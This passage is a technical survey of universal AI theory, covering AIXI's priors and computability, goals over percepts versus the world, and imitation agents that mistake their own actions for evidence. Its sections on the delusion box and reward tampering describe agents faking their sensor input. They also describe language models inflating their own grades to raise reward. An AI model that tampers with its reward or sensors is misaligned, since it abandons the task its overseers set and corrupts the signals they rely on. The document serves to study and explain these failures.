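This sum is the policy's expected reward in the mixture $\xi$, which is what AIXI maximises. AIXI therefore has the highest score by definition, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also notes, and its score is not separate evidence that it would do well in any particular world.

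Hutter also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But this doesn't distinguish AIXI from other policies, because Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that every policy has this property, including pulling levers at random. Whenever two policies differ after some history, the class contains, for either policy, an environment that leads to that history and then gives a reward of 1 forever for that policy's choice and 0 forever for the other's, so each policy does better than the other in some environment.

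### A prior that forbids exploration

The same paper shows how much AIXI's behaviour depends on the language that sets its prior weights. Pick any computable policy, such as always pulling Right. Now construct an environment $\nu$ that behaves like the ordinary mixture $\xi$ as long as the agent follows that policy, and pays 0 forever from the moment it does anything else. Leike and Hutter's "dogmatic prior" corresponds to the mixture

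$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

Every environment still has a positive weight, so this is a legitimate universal prior. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent is 99% sure that leaving the policy means ruin. On a scale where a dollar at every step is worth 1, pulling Left can be worth at most about 0.01, while an agent used to Right's payments expects 0.62 from continuing, so it pulls Right. As long as it keeps pulling Right, both parts of the mixture predict the same percepts, so its 99% confidence never changes. The agent would try something else only if it came to expect less than $\varepsilon$ from the policy.

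Dogmatic priors can make AIXI imitate any computable policy almost perfectly, however bad the policy is. For example, an AIXI that is dogmatic about a policy that predicts only every third bit correctly scores a third, while random guessing scores a half. An AIXI that cares only about its next reward avoids this failure in this task, because the prospect of later punishment does not affect its choices. Leike and Hutter also use the construction to show that, with suitable weights, an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on the intelligence measure.

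Solomonoff's predictor eventually recovers from a strange choice of language because the data it receives don't depend on its predictions, whereas AIXI's actions help determine which data it receives. An agent that is 99% sure that pulling a lever would be ruinous is right, given that belief, to leave the lever alone, but it then never gets the data that would correct the belief if it were wrong.

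How worrying this is depends on whether a reasonable language could have such a prior. Leike and Hutter prove that bad priors exist, but they don't show that any familiar programming language produces one, and they call their own examples unnatural. Excluding them by rule has proved difficult. One proposal is to accept only languages with short translators to and from a reference language. But someone still has to choose the reference language, and the rule may still admit the dogmatic language, since the translator into it from the ordinary one needs only about 7 bits when $\varepsilon = 0.01$. *The Wrong Razor* (2026) objects more generally that, on any finite list of hypotheses, every prior that rules nothing out is a simplicity prior for some code, to within a factor of two, so a preference for simplicity doesn't select a prior until someone has chosen the code. For example, probabilities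 of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 fit code words of 1, 2 and 3 bits, whose weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125.

### Forcing the agent to explore

The usual remedy is to add exploration that is not optimal by the agent's own calculation. In Thompson sampling, for example, the agent draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were real. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) lists Thompson sampling among the repairs for AIXI's failure to converge to optimal behaviour. Another agent, BayesExp, approaches optimal value on average over time in every environment in the class, whichever language is used to set the weights. No agent can meet the stricter standard of approaching optimal value at every step in all of those environments.

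Leike and Hutter doubt that even the weaker standard is the right one. To meet it, BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that are very likely, by its own estimate, to be extremely damaging or dangerous. The standard also compares the agent only with the best it can still do, so an agent can meet it by walking into a trap where no action earns any reward, since every action there is optimal.

### How close can a computer get?

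No program computes AIXI, whatever language sets its weights. Leike and Hutter prove this by contradiction. If such a program existed, an environment could run a copy of it, give no reward as long as the agent did what the copy did, and give a reward of 1 at every step after the first departure. This environment would be computable, so AIXI would give it some weight $w$ above zero. By the on-policy guarantee, the reward AIXI expected from following its policy would approach zero and eventually fall below $w$. Departing would be worth at least $w$, so AIXI would have to depart from its own policy, which is impossible.

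Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that AIXI, under its standard definition, is not even limit computable, at least for some choices of language. If it were, some program could print a series of guesses at AIXI's next action that eventually settled on the right one, though nobody could tell when it had settled. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) had described AIXI as limit computable.

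Leike and Hutter found two obstacles to making the agent limit computable. If two actions have exactly equal values, no amount of extra precision will confirm the tie. The standard definition of value for an endless future also counts only the rewards in histories that never end, and no finite computation can confirm that a history will go on forever. Leike and Hutter get a limit-computable agent by accepting any policy whose value is within a small $\varepsilon$ of the best, and by counting all rewards, including those from worlds that later stop. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* adds a limit-computable agent based on BayesExp, so an agent that explores more can still be limit computable.

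In August 2026, *An Anytime Algorithm for Mixing the Computable Measures* presented an alternative to Solomonoff's prior for the predictor, a limit-computable mixture of all computable probability measures. Hutter and Andrej Muchnik had conjectured that no such mixture existed.

Limit computability puts no bound on how long a computation takes. With two actions and two possible percepts per step, an agent looking ahead ten steps has to consider about a million histories for each environment. *From AGI to ASI* concludes that brute-force approximations would need very rapidly growing computing power for steady gains in intelligence.

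### Is AIXI a good starting point for theory?

Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student advised by Hutter, argued in several essays in 2026 that it is. *The AIXI Perspective on AI Safety* describes AIXI as a predictor whose internal workings nobody can interpret, combined with a planner that uses the predictions to pursue reward. Wyeth thinks current AI systems are fairly similar, since developers first train a network to predict and then train it on rewards. He concedes that the second stage produces a policy with no separate planning step to inspect.

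AIXI Labs, a safety organisation that Wyeth helped to start in July 2026, adds that textbook reinforcement learning often assumes there are no traps, meaning mistakes that an agent cannot recover from. This leaves out a central difficulty of AI safety, which is how to teach an agent that could do something irreversible before the teaching is finished. Wyeth's "modest stance" is that AIXI is the simplest model rich enough to express such problems.

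AIXI Labs makes the stronger claim that agents trained to pursue long-term reward converge towards "some version of AIXI" as they become more powerful, but says that this needs to be made more rigorous. More rigour is needed because, for any computable policy, a dogmatic prior yields a version of AIXI that performs almost identically to that policy in every environment. The claim therefore predicts little unless it restricts the prior.

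A commenter on the announcement raised a different objection, that theorists can plausibly define a sequence of agents that converges to AIXI, but this gives no reason to think that companies' training methods produce such a sequence. AIXI maximises a reward that is part of its percepts, whereas developers use reward to signal what they want and keep the training methods for which that signal works. On this view, the better idealisation is an agent that tries to work out what a person wants.

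Another commenter objected that AIXI has its goal built in, so it cannot represent a system that has learned the wrong goal in training. Wyeth replied that AIXI still has to learn what produces its rewards, because their source is part of the environment. If a false hypothesis about that source has too much prior weight, and exploration never corrects it, AIXI may behave much like a system with the wrong goal. This covers mistaken beliefs about reward, but not a system that isn't pursuing reward at all. Wyeth accepts that the two cases differ. But he thinks the distinction between goals and beliefs can be fragile, and that AIXI's mistaken beliefs may already capture what matters about wrong goals, though he says he is confused about this.

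The broadest disagreement is about whether theorists should expect a better theory. In *"We Are Confused About Agency"*, Wyeth compares agency to biological life, which has common principles but many different mechanisms. He thinks expected utility works well for ideal agents and doesn't expect an equally clean theory of agents with limited computation. One critic answered that the known anomalies of expected utility are clues to a better theory, as the anomalies of classical physics were before Einstein. Another argued that a proper theory of limited agents should yield the ideal agent as the limits are lifted. Wyeth replied that any such theory would have to meet this condition, but that the condition gives no reason to think such a theory exists.

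## What can a fixed goal refer to, and can corrupted sensors satisfy it?

AIXI's goal refers to one number in each percept. More generally, a utility function can take four kinds of input: the agent's actions, its percepts, the states of its environment and its own internal states. A vacuum cleaner's goal could be to run its suction motor, receive reports of clean squares, make the squares clean, or have a memory that lists them as clean. A goal can also combine inputs. For example, someone who wants to reduce suffering but refuses to lie to do it cares about both the state of the environment and their own actions.

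The last three cleaners behave alike while the sensor works and the memory records its reports correctly, so an observer often can't tell which goal an agent has. For example, a person might refuse to enter a perfect simulation of a happy life because they care about the world itself, or because their utility function over percepts gives a very low score to the percept of stepping into the machine. The second explanation is more contrived, but the behaviour doesn't rule it out. The goals lead to different behaviour once the agent can change what its sensors report.

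### Utility over histories

A utility function over histories can depend on more than the latest reward, so it can express goals that can't be checked from any single percept, such as returning to the charging dock within ten steps of every low-battery warning. However, some of these functions have no best policy. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of an agent that may press a button once, at any step $t$, for a utility of $1 - 1/t$. Pressing at step 2 earns 0.5 and pressing at step 10 earns 0.9. Waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. The paper's continuity condition excludes such functions.

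The designer also has to score histories that stop. Some of AIXI's hypotheses leave part of the probability unassigned, and the same paper shows that what the agent should do depends on how this missing part is interpreted. Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 1. A risky action gives a reward of 2 with probability one half, and the hypothesis leaves the other half unassigned. The steps have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so always playing safe is worth 1. If the missing half means death, always taking the risk is worth 2/3. If it instead means that the agent doesn't know what comes next, and the agent assumes it will get the environment's lowest reward, which is 1, from then on, taking the risk is worth 4/3 and is the better choice. The paper finds no strong argument that the missing probability corresponds to death.

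Under either reading, a goal defined on histories gives the same score to an accurate report and a faked one.

### Declared goals and when to drop them

Belief-desire-intention agents store their goals as sentences, such as "both squares are clean", so these goals appear to be about the world. The agents also need a rule for when to stop pursuing a goal. *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) describes an agent's commitment to a goal by the conditions under which the agent may drop it. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) defines three such rules.

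| Commitment | The agent keeps an intention until |
|---|---|
| Blind | it believes it has achieved it |
| Single-minded | it believes it has achieved it, or no longer believes it is possible |
| Open-minded | it believes it has achieved it, or no longer has it as a goal |

If a wheel falls off, a blindly committed cleaner keeps trying to reach square B. A single-minded cleaner gives up when it stops believing it can get there. An open-minded cleaner would also give up if its owner cancelled the cleaning and it dropped the goal.

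Rao and Georgeff prove that a blindly committed agent will eventually believe it has achieved what it intends. The agent keeps the intention until it has that belief, and a separate axiom forbids keeping any intention forever, so it must eventually form the belief. They note that the result holds whether or not the agent ever acts on its intentions. They prove a more useful theorem for a single-minded agent that performs only intended actions and doesn't lose its beliefs about the outcome along the way. This theorem also guarantees only that the agent will *believe* it has succeeded. To conclude that it really has, Rao and Georgeff add an axiom that whatever the agent believes is true, which they admit is hard for real agents to satisfy.

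Goals in agent programming languages also depend on the agent's beliefs. *Goals in Agent Systems* (van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff, 2008) expresses several kinds of goal as conditions that a program checks against its stored beliefs. An achievement goal has a success condition and a failure condition, and the agent drops the goal when it believes that either condition holds. A maintenance goal, such as keeping the floor clean, stays inactive until the agent believes that the floor is dirty. If the sensor is stuck on "clean", the goal never becomes active. A query goal is even easier to satisfy by mistake, because the agent only needs to believe that something is true or believe that it is false.

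A faulty sensor can therefore make a BDI program stop pursuing a declared goal. But unlike an agent that maximises a function of its percepts, the program has no built-in reason to break its own sensor, because it searches for plans that make the goal sentence true.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) study this problem with an imaginary device, the delusion box, which sits between the world and the agent's sensors. One part of each action acts on the world as usual, and the other is a small program for the box. The world produces an observation, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives the result. At first the box passes observations through unchanged. The box stands for any shortcut by which an agent could control its own input, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward.

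Suppose a cleaner works in a flat where dirt keeps coming back, and its reward at each step is the reported fraction of the floor that is clean. Cleaning gives a reward of 0.6 per step, and the box can show a reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, a cleaner that is certain the box exists expects a total discounted reward of 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6 from cleaning and 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 from the box, so a reward-seeking cleaner uses the box.

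It does the same without being certain. Let $P$ be its probability that the box exists. Trying the box is worth at least $P$ per step, since the attempt earns no less than 0 if there is no box. Ring and Orseau then make a generous assumption in favour of honesty, that honest work would earn the full reward of 1 in any world without a box. Not using the box is then worth at most $0.6P + (1-P)$ per step, so the agent uses it at the latest when

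$$P > \frac{1}{2 - 0.6} \approx 0.71$$

If honest work earns 0.6 in every world, the threshold drops to 0.6. This agent can fake the reward without changing the rest of its percept, so it can still see the dirt.

Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1, once, when its observations satisfy some condition, such as seeing the whole floor clean. Each step of delay halves the value. Suppose that cleaning the floor takes ten steps and the box can show a clean floor in one. Cleaning is worth $2^{-10}$ and the box is worth at least $P \times 2^{-1}$, so the agent uses the box if $P$ exceeds 1/512. The box can satisfy the goal because the goal is defined only by observations, even though it was meant to be about the floor. But the box works by replacing those observations, so the agent can no longer see the real floor.

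The prediction-seeking agent scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. Simple worlds are easier to predict, so once the agent thinks it probably has a box, it programs the box to output something trivial, such as an endless row of zeros, and predicts that perfectly. It then no longer sees the real world, which it would sometimes predict wrongly.

A knowledge-seeking agent has the opposite preference. Its utility is higher when its history was less probable under its prior, so it tries to receive percepts that rule out as many candidate worlds as possible. The box is of little use for this because the agent wrote the program that produces its output. The agent can learn from that output that the box works, but nothing about the world behind it. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent will not use the box consistently. They argue this for a version that already knows its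 true environment and expect the learning version to behave similarly. They present all four results as "statements" supported by "arguments", which are less rigorous than theorems.

They suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best choice for a general AI. It resists this particular box only because the box cannot supply the knowledge it seeks, and an agent with that goal is no use to a person who wants a clean floor. A source of real noise may also distract an agent that seeks surprise. In experiments by Yuri Burda and colleagues, a curious agent could change the channel on a "noisy TV" inside its maze, and the TV drastically slowed its learning.

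### Utility over a learned model

In a reply published in 2012, Bill Hibbard kept the ordinary goal but applied it to a model of the environment. His agent uses its history to learn this model, which includes parts of the environment that the agent doesn't observe directly. The utility function scores the states of the model, so the agent evaluates an action by its predicted effect on the modelled world and uses percepts only as evidence about that world.

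For the cleaner, the utility becomes the fraction of the floor that is clean according to the model. Suppose a cleaner that keeps working while the box hides the dirt from it would keep 0.4 of the floor clean, and an idle cleaner would soon have none of it clean. For simplicity, we calculate the totals as if both levels were constant from the first step.

| Behaviour | Reward shown per step | Clean fraction in the model | Total for the reward-seeker | Total under Hibbard's proposal |
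|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works, box off | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6 | 6 |
| Works blind, box on | 1 | 0.4 | 10 | 4 |
| Idle, box on | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The reward-seeker is indifferent between the last two rows, so once it has turned on the box, it has no reason to clean. Under Hibbard's proposal, the box has no benefit and makes cleaning harder, because the cleaner needs accurate reports to find the dirt.

Bayes' rule explains why the faked report doesn't raise the agent's estimate. Suppose the cleaner thinks a square is equally likely to be clean or dirty, its sensor is otherwise perfect, and there is a probability $q$ that the box is forcing the report "clean". After that report, the probability that the square is clean is

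$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5q} = \frac{1}{1+q}$$

An agent that has itself turned on the box knows that $q = 1$, so its estimate stays at 0.5. If someone else has tampered with the sensor and the agent puts $q$ at 0.1, the report raises its estimate to 0.91. Corrupted sensors can therefore still fool this agent. The proposal removes the agent's incentive to corrupt them, provided it judges its plans by what it knows now rather than by what it would believe after being fooled.

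The agent's model may be wrong. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a short note by Hibbard, accepts that the agent needs an accurate model but says that an agent without one has simpler problems. Hibbard's example is, roughly, that someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair. This is a fair answer to the concern about accuracy, but it doesn't help a designer who has an accurate model and cannot tell which part of it represents the floor.

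### Finding the goal in the model

A learned model may consist of thousands of numbered states or millions of numerical weights, none of them labelled "clean". Somebody has to work out which of its states count as a clean floor, without having seen the model in advance. The designers might show the agent rooms that they have marked as clean or dirty. If the sensor worked in every example, the marks fit both the floor being clean and the sensor reporting that it is clean. Both are features of the modelled world, because the sensor is part of that world. If the goal is matched to the sensor's report, the agent still uses the box, even though its utility function is model-based.

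A goal that refers to the right thing at first can also stop doing so when the agent changes its model. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. The goal is easy to state in terms of moving atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its utility function no longer assigns a value to any state, and the agent can't plan until it has translated its goal into the new model's terms. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things that a model contains.

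Goals about percepts avoid the crisis, since the possible percepts stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc gives AIXI as an example but finds this solution unsatisfactory. People who build agents care about what happens in the world, and a reward signal is a stand-in that the agent may try to manipulate. A designer who defines the goal in terms of the model to escape the delusion box therefore has to deal with the translation problem.

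De Blanc's own method translates the goal by comparing the structure of the two models, without using the names of their states. It looks for a map from the states of the new model to those of the old one, and another map back. With a good pair of maps, translating a state into the other model, predicting the result of an action there and translating back should give nearly the same answer as predicting it directly. The two models should also predict similar observations.

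In De Blanc's test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc ran a simple search ten times from random starting points and kept the best result, which matches each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, the new second cell with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. The new middle cell is split about evenly between the old second and third cells. The translated goal gives a utility of 1 to the new right end and 0 to the other cells, which is what most people would expect.

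A goal in the middle of the corridor is harder to translate. If the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four cells, the same map would assign a utility of 1 to the fourth cell in the new model and about 0.5 to the third. The old cell was both third from the left and second from the right, and those are different cells in the new model. The map assigns the higher utility to the cell second from the right because of how the corridor is built. Whether the designer would agree depends on why they chose the original cell, and the four-cell model doesn't include that reason.

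De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. Even in a corridor of five cells, the search got stuck at several inferior answers. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same. The paper was meant to start work on the problem, and its corridor example is much simpler than the change from atoms to quantum fields.

### Reward tampering

Recent papers call an agent's interference with its own reward "reward tampering" or "wireheading". The second term comes from experiments in which rats stimulated their own brains through implanted electrodes. An agent can interfere with the input to its reward function, as in the delusion box, or rewrite the function itself, which is a form of self-modification.

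Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove a simple version of the delusion-box result for partially observable worlds. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and depend only on what the agent observes. One action, available in every state, always produces an observed reward of 1, while honest actions produce at most $r_{\text{task}} < 1$ on average. Tampering forever is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$. Even an agent that works honestly for one step and then behaves optimally can expect at most $r_{\text{task}} + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so

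$$Q(\text{tamper}) - Q(\text{honest}) \ge 1 - r_{\text{task}}$$

The cleaner loses at least 0.4 by taking one step without tampering. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) includes a related proposition that a single act of tampering beats every course of action without tampering if it fixes every future reward at a level above anything the agent could legitimately earn.

Africa and Ting's proof assumes that reward depends only on observations, so it applies to a language model that grades its own work and receives the grade as its reward, but not to Hibbard's agent. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, this way. On a summarisation task, the Llama model's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. With an external grader, both were about 0.20. When the model graded itself but the grades didn't affect its reward, it still overrated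 its summaries by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when they determined the reward. Much of the inflation was therefore overconfidence, and the rest came from control over the reward. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got 75% of the answers right, so tampering didn't always replace the task.

One might hope to remove the incentive by limiting how much tampering can earn. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested this with a reward modelled on hunger. An agent in a small grid world has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It has three needs, for exploring, grasping and opening, and each starts at 0.5. Its discomfort $D$ is the sum of their squares, 0.75 at the start, and it earns a reward at each step equal to the fall in $D$. Over a whole episode of $T$ steps, the intermediate terms cancel:

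$$(D_0 - D_1) + (D_1 - D_2) + \dots + (D_{T-1} - D_T) = D_0 - D_T \le 0.75$$

The agent also gets a button that sets all its needs to zero. It can earn at most 0.75 in total from its needs, however often it presses the button, and it gets a separate task reward for reaching the goal. In all 200 layouts that Metoyer checked, some route to the goal earned more than 0.75 overall. The best policy presses the button once or twice and still reaches the goal.

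Agents trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, didn't find that policy. They learned to solve the task in 2 of 80 training runs with the button and in 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, they succeeded in 0 of 20 runs with the button and in 20 of 20 without it. In one comparison, agents with only the task reward succeeded in 11 of 20 runs, while those that also had the reward for needs and the button succeeded in 1. Their policies stayed close to random, so these agents had not learned a clever way to cheat. The easy reward seems to have kept them from learning much at all. With a penalty of 0.1 for each press, agents learned to solve the task in every run.

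Ring and Orseau's arguments are about agents that already choose the best policy for their utility function, but Metoyer's agents failed at a task that their best policy would have completed. A theorem about optimal policies can therefore fail to cover tampering that happens during learning. It is also uncertain whether a trained agent has the reward as its goal. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, warns against assuming that an agent trained on a reward function will adopt it as its utility function. It argues that a theory predicting an agent's effective utility function from its training would be an important advance in AI safety.

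## What goes wrong when an agent takes its own actions as evidence?

AIXI predicts its percepts but not its actions, and it learns nothing about the world from its own choice of actions. A language model, by contrast, is a joint model, meaning that it predicts both actions and percepts. Developers train it to predict whole texts, including what the people in those texts said and did, and then use the same predictor to produce new text.

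Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) show in *Shaking the foundations* how an agent that uses a joint model can mistake its own actions for evidence. In their example, a customer at a fast-food restaurant asks a chatbot what is on the menu, and the chatbot guesses cheeseburgers. In the conversations it learned from, the people who answered such questions knew the menu, so their answers were good evidence about it. The chatbot treats its own guess as the same kind of evidence, and so comes to believe it. Even after the customer says the menu is tacos, the chatbot returns to cheeseburgers. Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion.

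### The prize and the frog

In the smallest example, one box holds a prize and another holds a frog, with each arrangement equally likely. An expert who knows where the prize is opens the right box every time. A model learns from many such rounds. Its training data include which box the expert opens and what is inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

Before a round starts, the model gives each box a probability of 1/2 of holding the prize. Once the expert opens a box, the model predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, since the expert would otherwise have opened the other one. This prediction is always right.

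Now the expert leaves, and the model has to open a box itself. It draws its action from its own predictions, which amounts to tossing a coin. If it then updates as it did before, it becomes certain that the prize is in whichever box it picked and that it will win, although it actually wins half the time.

The expert's choice was evidence because it depended on where the prize was. The coin toss doesn't depend on that, so it gives no information about which box holds the prize.

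A less reliable expert produces a milder version of the same error. Let $\theta$ be the box with the prize and $a$ the box that the agent opens. If the expert is right 90% of the time, a model that conditions on its own choice of box 1 gets

$$P(\theta=1 \mid a=1) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5} = 0.9$$

It expects to win 90% of the time and still wins 50% of the time.

### Seeing and setting

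The remedy comes from the theory of causal inference, which distinguishes seeing that a variable has some value from setting it to that value. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, illustrate this with an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. How long a farmer's sprinkler runs depends on the season. Someone who sees it running can infer something about the season, and therefore about how much rain to expect, but someone who turns it on by hand learns nothing about either. Pearl writes $do(a)$ for a value that someone has set from outside the model. To calculate with it, one deletes the factor that links the variable to its usual causes and keeps the others.

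For an agent that has taken action $a$ and received percept $e$, the two ways of updating are

$$P(\theta \mid a, e) = \frac{P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(e \mid \theta, a)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(\theta')\,P(a \mid \theta')\,P(e \mid \theta', a)} \qquad P(\theta \mid do(a), e) = \frac{P(\theta)\,P(e \mid \theta, a)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(\theta')\,P(e \mid \theta', a)}$$

The formula on the left contains the factor $P(a \mid \theta)$, the probability that the expert would take action $a$ if the prize were in box $\theta$, which the formula on the right omits. Before the box is open, the agent has no percept to update on either, so an agent that treats its choice as an intervention still gives each box a probability of 1/2.

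| Expert | Predicted chance of winning, own choice as evidence | Predicted chance, own choice as intervention | True chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Right 90% of the time | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

AIXI and most reinforcement-learning agents already use the formula on the right, so they never face the problem.

A joint model needs more than probabilities to apply the correction. Suppose that a host waits until the agent has chosen a box and then puts the prize in it. The choice and the prize always match, exactly as they did with the perfect expert, so the two situations have the same joint probabilities. But with the host, the agent's choice really does determine where the prize is, and it should be certain of winning. Ortega and colleagues conclude that an agent has to know the causal order of events before it can work out what its interventions imply. (Philosophers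 disagree about whether an agent's own choice can ever be legitimate evidence about the world, but a coin toss that has nothing to do with the prize is not a hard case.)

### Repeated choices

Ortega and colleagues tested whether an agent that acts many times notices its mistake, using a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. An expert who knows which arm is best pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The imitator has a correct model of the machine and the expert but doesn't know which arm is best.

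Suppose it pulls arm 3 and gets nothing. Its probability that arm 3 is best was 0.2. If it treats the pull as an intervention, the new probability is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.25}{0.2 \times 0.25 + 0.8 \times 0.75} \approx 0.08$$

If it also treats the pull as evidence, the new probability is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.6 \times 0.25}{0.2 \times 0.6 \times 0.25 + 0.8 \times 0.1 \times 0.75} \approx 0.33$$

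The failed pull has made the agent more confident in arm 3. An expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best one, but a failure is only three times as likely if the arm isn't the best. So each failed pull doubles the odds of arm 3 against any other arm the agent hasn't tried, and the agent becomes more likely to pull arm 3 again.

Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 pulls for each way of updating. Two of the three agents that conditioned on their own actions got stuck on a bad arm. One of them pulled arm 3 nineteen times and won five times. The three agents that treated their actions as interventions tried several arms at first, and each chose the best arm in at least four of its last five pulls. Six runs are too few to measure how often agents get stuck, but the results fit the arithmetic.

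The corrected agent draws each action from $P(a_{t+1} \mid do(a_{1:t}), e_{1:t})$. In practice, it can do this in three moves:

1. Draw a hypothesis $\theta$ at random according to its current beliefs.
2. Do what the expert would do if that hypothesis were true.
3. Update the beliefs on the percept that follows, and not on the action.

Ortega and Daniel Braun published this procedure in 2010 as the Bayesian control rule. If the expert for each hypothesis is the best policy for that hypothetical world, the rule is Thompson sampling, the exploration method also used to repair AIXI. Statisticians had long used Thompson sampling because it worked well. The Bayesian control rule derives it from the requirement that the agent imitate an expert without treating its own actions as evidence. The agent explores because it is uncertain, and stops as its percepts narrow down the hypotheses. Under broad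 conditions, its behaviour converges to the expert's.

The same error can arise when a designer conditions a joint model on the outcome they want, such as a high score, and lets the model predict the actions that go with it. For example, a model might have learned from games against strong and weak opponents, with most of the wins against weak ones. If the designer conditions on winning, the model infers that its opponent is probably weak and plays accordingly, although conditioning on a win has no effect on the opponent's actual strength.

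### When the error disappears

If the agent can see $\theta$, both formulas give the same answer, because the action has nothing left to reveal. An imitator that sees which box holds the prize simply opens it. The error also becomes harmless when percepts soon settle the question. With the expert who is right 90% of the time, finding a frog in box 1 proves that the prize is in box 2, whichever formula the agent uses. (With the perfect expert, an agent that conditions on its own choice has given the frog a probability of zero, so Bayes' rule leaves it dividing zero by zero.)

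Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible in many practical domains for this reason. For example, a driver's camera view may already contain most of the information an expert would use to make a decision. But they expect serious errors when the percepts are ambiguous and the agent cannot collect better ones. In text, the hidden $\theta$ might be what a writer knew, intended or felt, which a reader often cannot recover from the words alone.

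### Teaching a model the difference

To apply the corrected rule, an agent has to track which parts of its history it produced. Animals face a related problem, since their own movements change what they sense. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also sends a copy to the sensory system. Ortega and colleagues draw this parallel and mention the hypothesis that the copy is why people cannot tickle themselves.

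*Disentangling Reafferent Effects by Doing Nothing* (Wilkins and Stathis, 2023) describes a classic experiment on this mechanism. A fly inside a striped cylinder turns to steady itself when the cylinder rotates. When the fly turns of its own accord in a stationary cylinder, the stripes move across its eyes in much the same way, but the reflex doesn't occur. The experimenters then rotated the fly's head by 180 degrees, which swapped its eyes. After that, the fly spun whenever it moved of its own accord, because the stripes moved opposite to the direction its brain had predicted. The parallel with self-delusion is loose, because the fly's brain discounts the sensory effects of a movement, whereas the corrected agent learns from the effects of its action and discounts only the fact that it chose it.

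A sequence model such as a language model receives actions and percepts as one stream of symbols. Ortega and colleagues propose teaching it to distinguish them with two training signals. For percepts, the trainer uses a "factual" signal, which penalises the model more the less probability it gave to the percept that arrived. For actions, the trainer uses a "counterfactual" signal. The model predicts what the expert would do, samples its own action from that prediction and carries it out. The expert, who knows $\theta$, then reveals what they would have done at that point, and the trainer penalises the model for giving that answer a low probability. The history continues from the model's own action and doesn't include the expert's answer.

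This works because the model has no access to $\theta$ when it acts. Its own past choices in the training histories therefore carry no information about $\theta$, and it gets the lowest penalty by not treating them as evidence. In the box game, the model finds a prize in only half of the rounds where it opens box 1, so it learns to predict 1/2. Ortega and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible model that minimises both penalties will predict $P(a_t \mid do(a_{<t}), e_{<t})$, as the corrected rule requires.

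The method needs an expert who can respond to whatever the model does, so a set of recordings is not enough. When the model's action differs from the expert's, the recording no longer shows what would have happened next. The trainer cannot switch to another recording that starts with the model's action, because $\theta$ may have been different there. Even a data set that contained every possible sequence would have this problem. In 2021 Ortega and colleagues considered the problem open and thought a solution would need assumptions about what the hidden factors were.

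### A universal imitator

*Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) applies the same rule to an agent with a Solomonoff-style prior. The agent's hypotheses are programs that generate entire histories, including the actions, whereas AIXI's hypotheses are environments. Each program $p$ gives a probability $\nu_p(e \mid ha)$ to the next percept, which the agent uses to update the program's weight by Bayes' rule. Each program also gives a probability $\nu_p(a \mid h)$ to the action, but the agent leaves this out of the update. To act, the agent draws a program according to these weights and does what that program would do next. The definition does not mention reward, which is only one of the things that may appear among the percepts.

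Two programs may predict the same percepts but recommend different actions. If the agent's actions never count as evidence, the agent cannot learn from its percepts which program to follow. The original Bayesian control rule usually avoided this problem by pairing each environment with its best policy, but defining the best policy requires a goal.

Ortega's solution is to let the world sometimes supply the action. In an endless series of translation exercises, for example, a coin flip after each exercise determines whether the answer appears on the page or the agent has to write it, and the agent can't predict the result. A printed answer is a percept, so it counts as evidence. Since the coin flip doesn't depend on the answers, what the agent learns from the printed ones also applies to those it has to write.

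The theorem compares the agent's answer with the one that the world would have printed. Let $D_t$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two probability distributions at the agent's $t$-th turn, a measure of difference that is zero when they are identical. Then

$$\sum_{t \ge 1} \mathbb{E}[D_t] \le r\,C_\mu, \qquad C_\mu = -\ln w(\mu)$$

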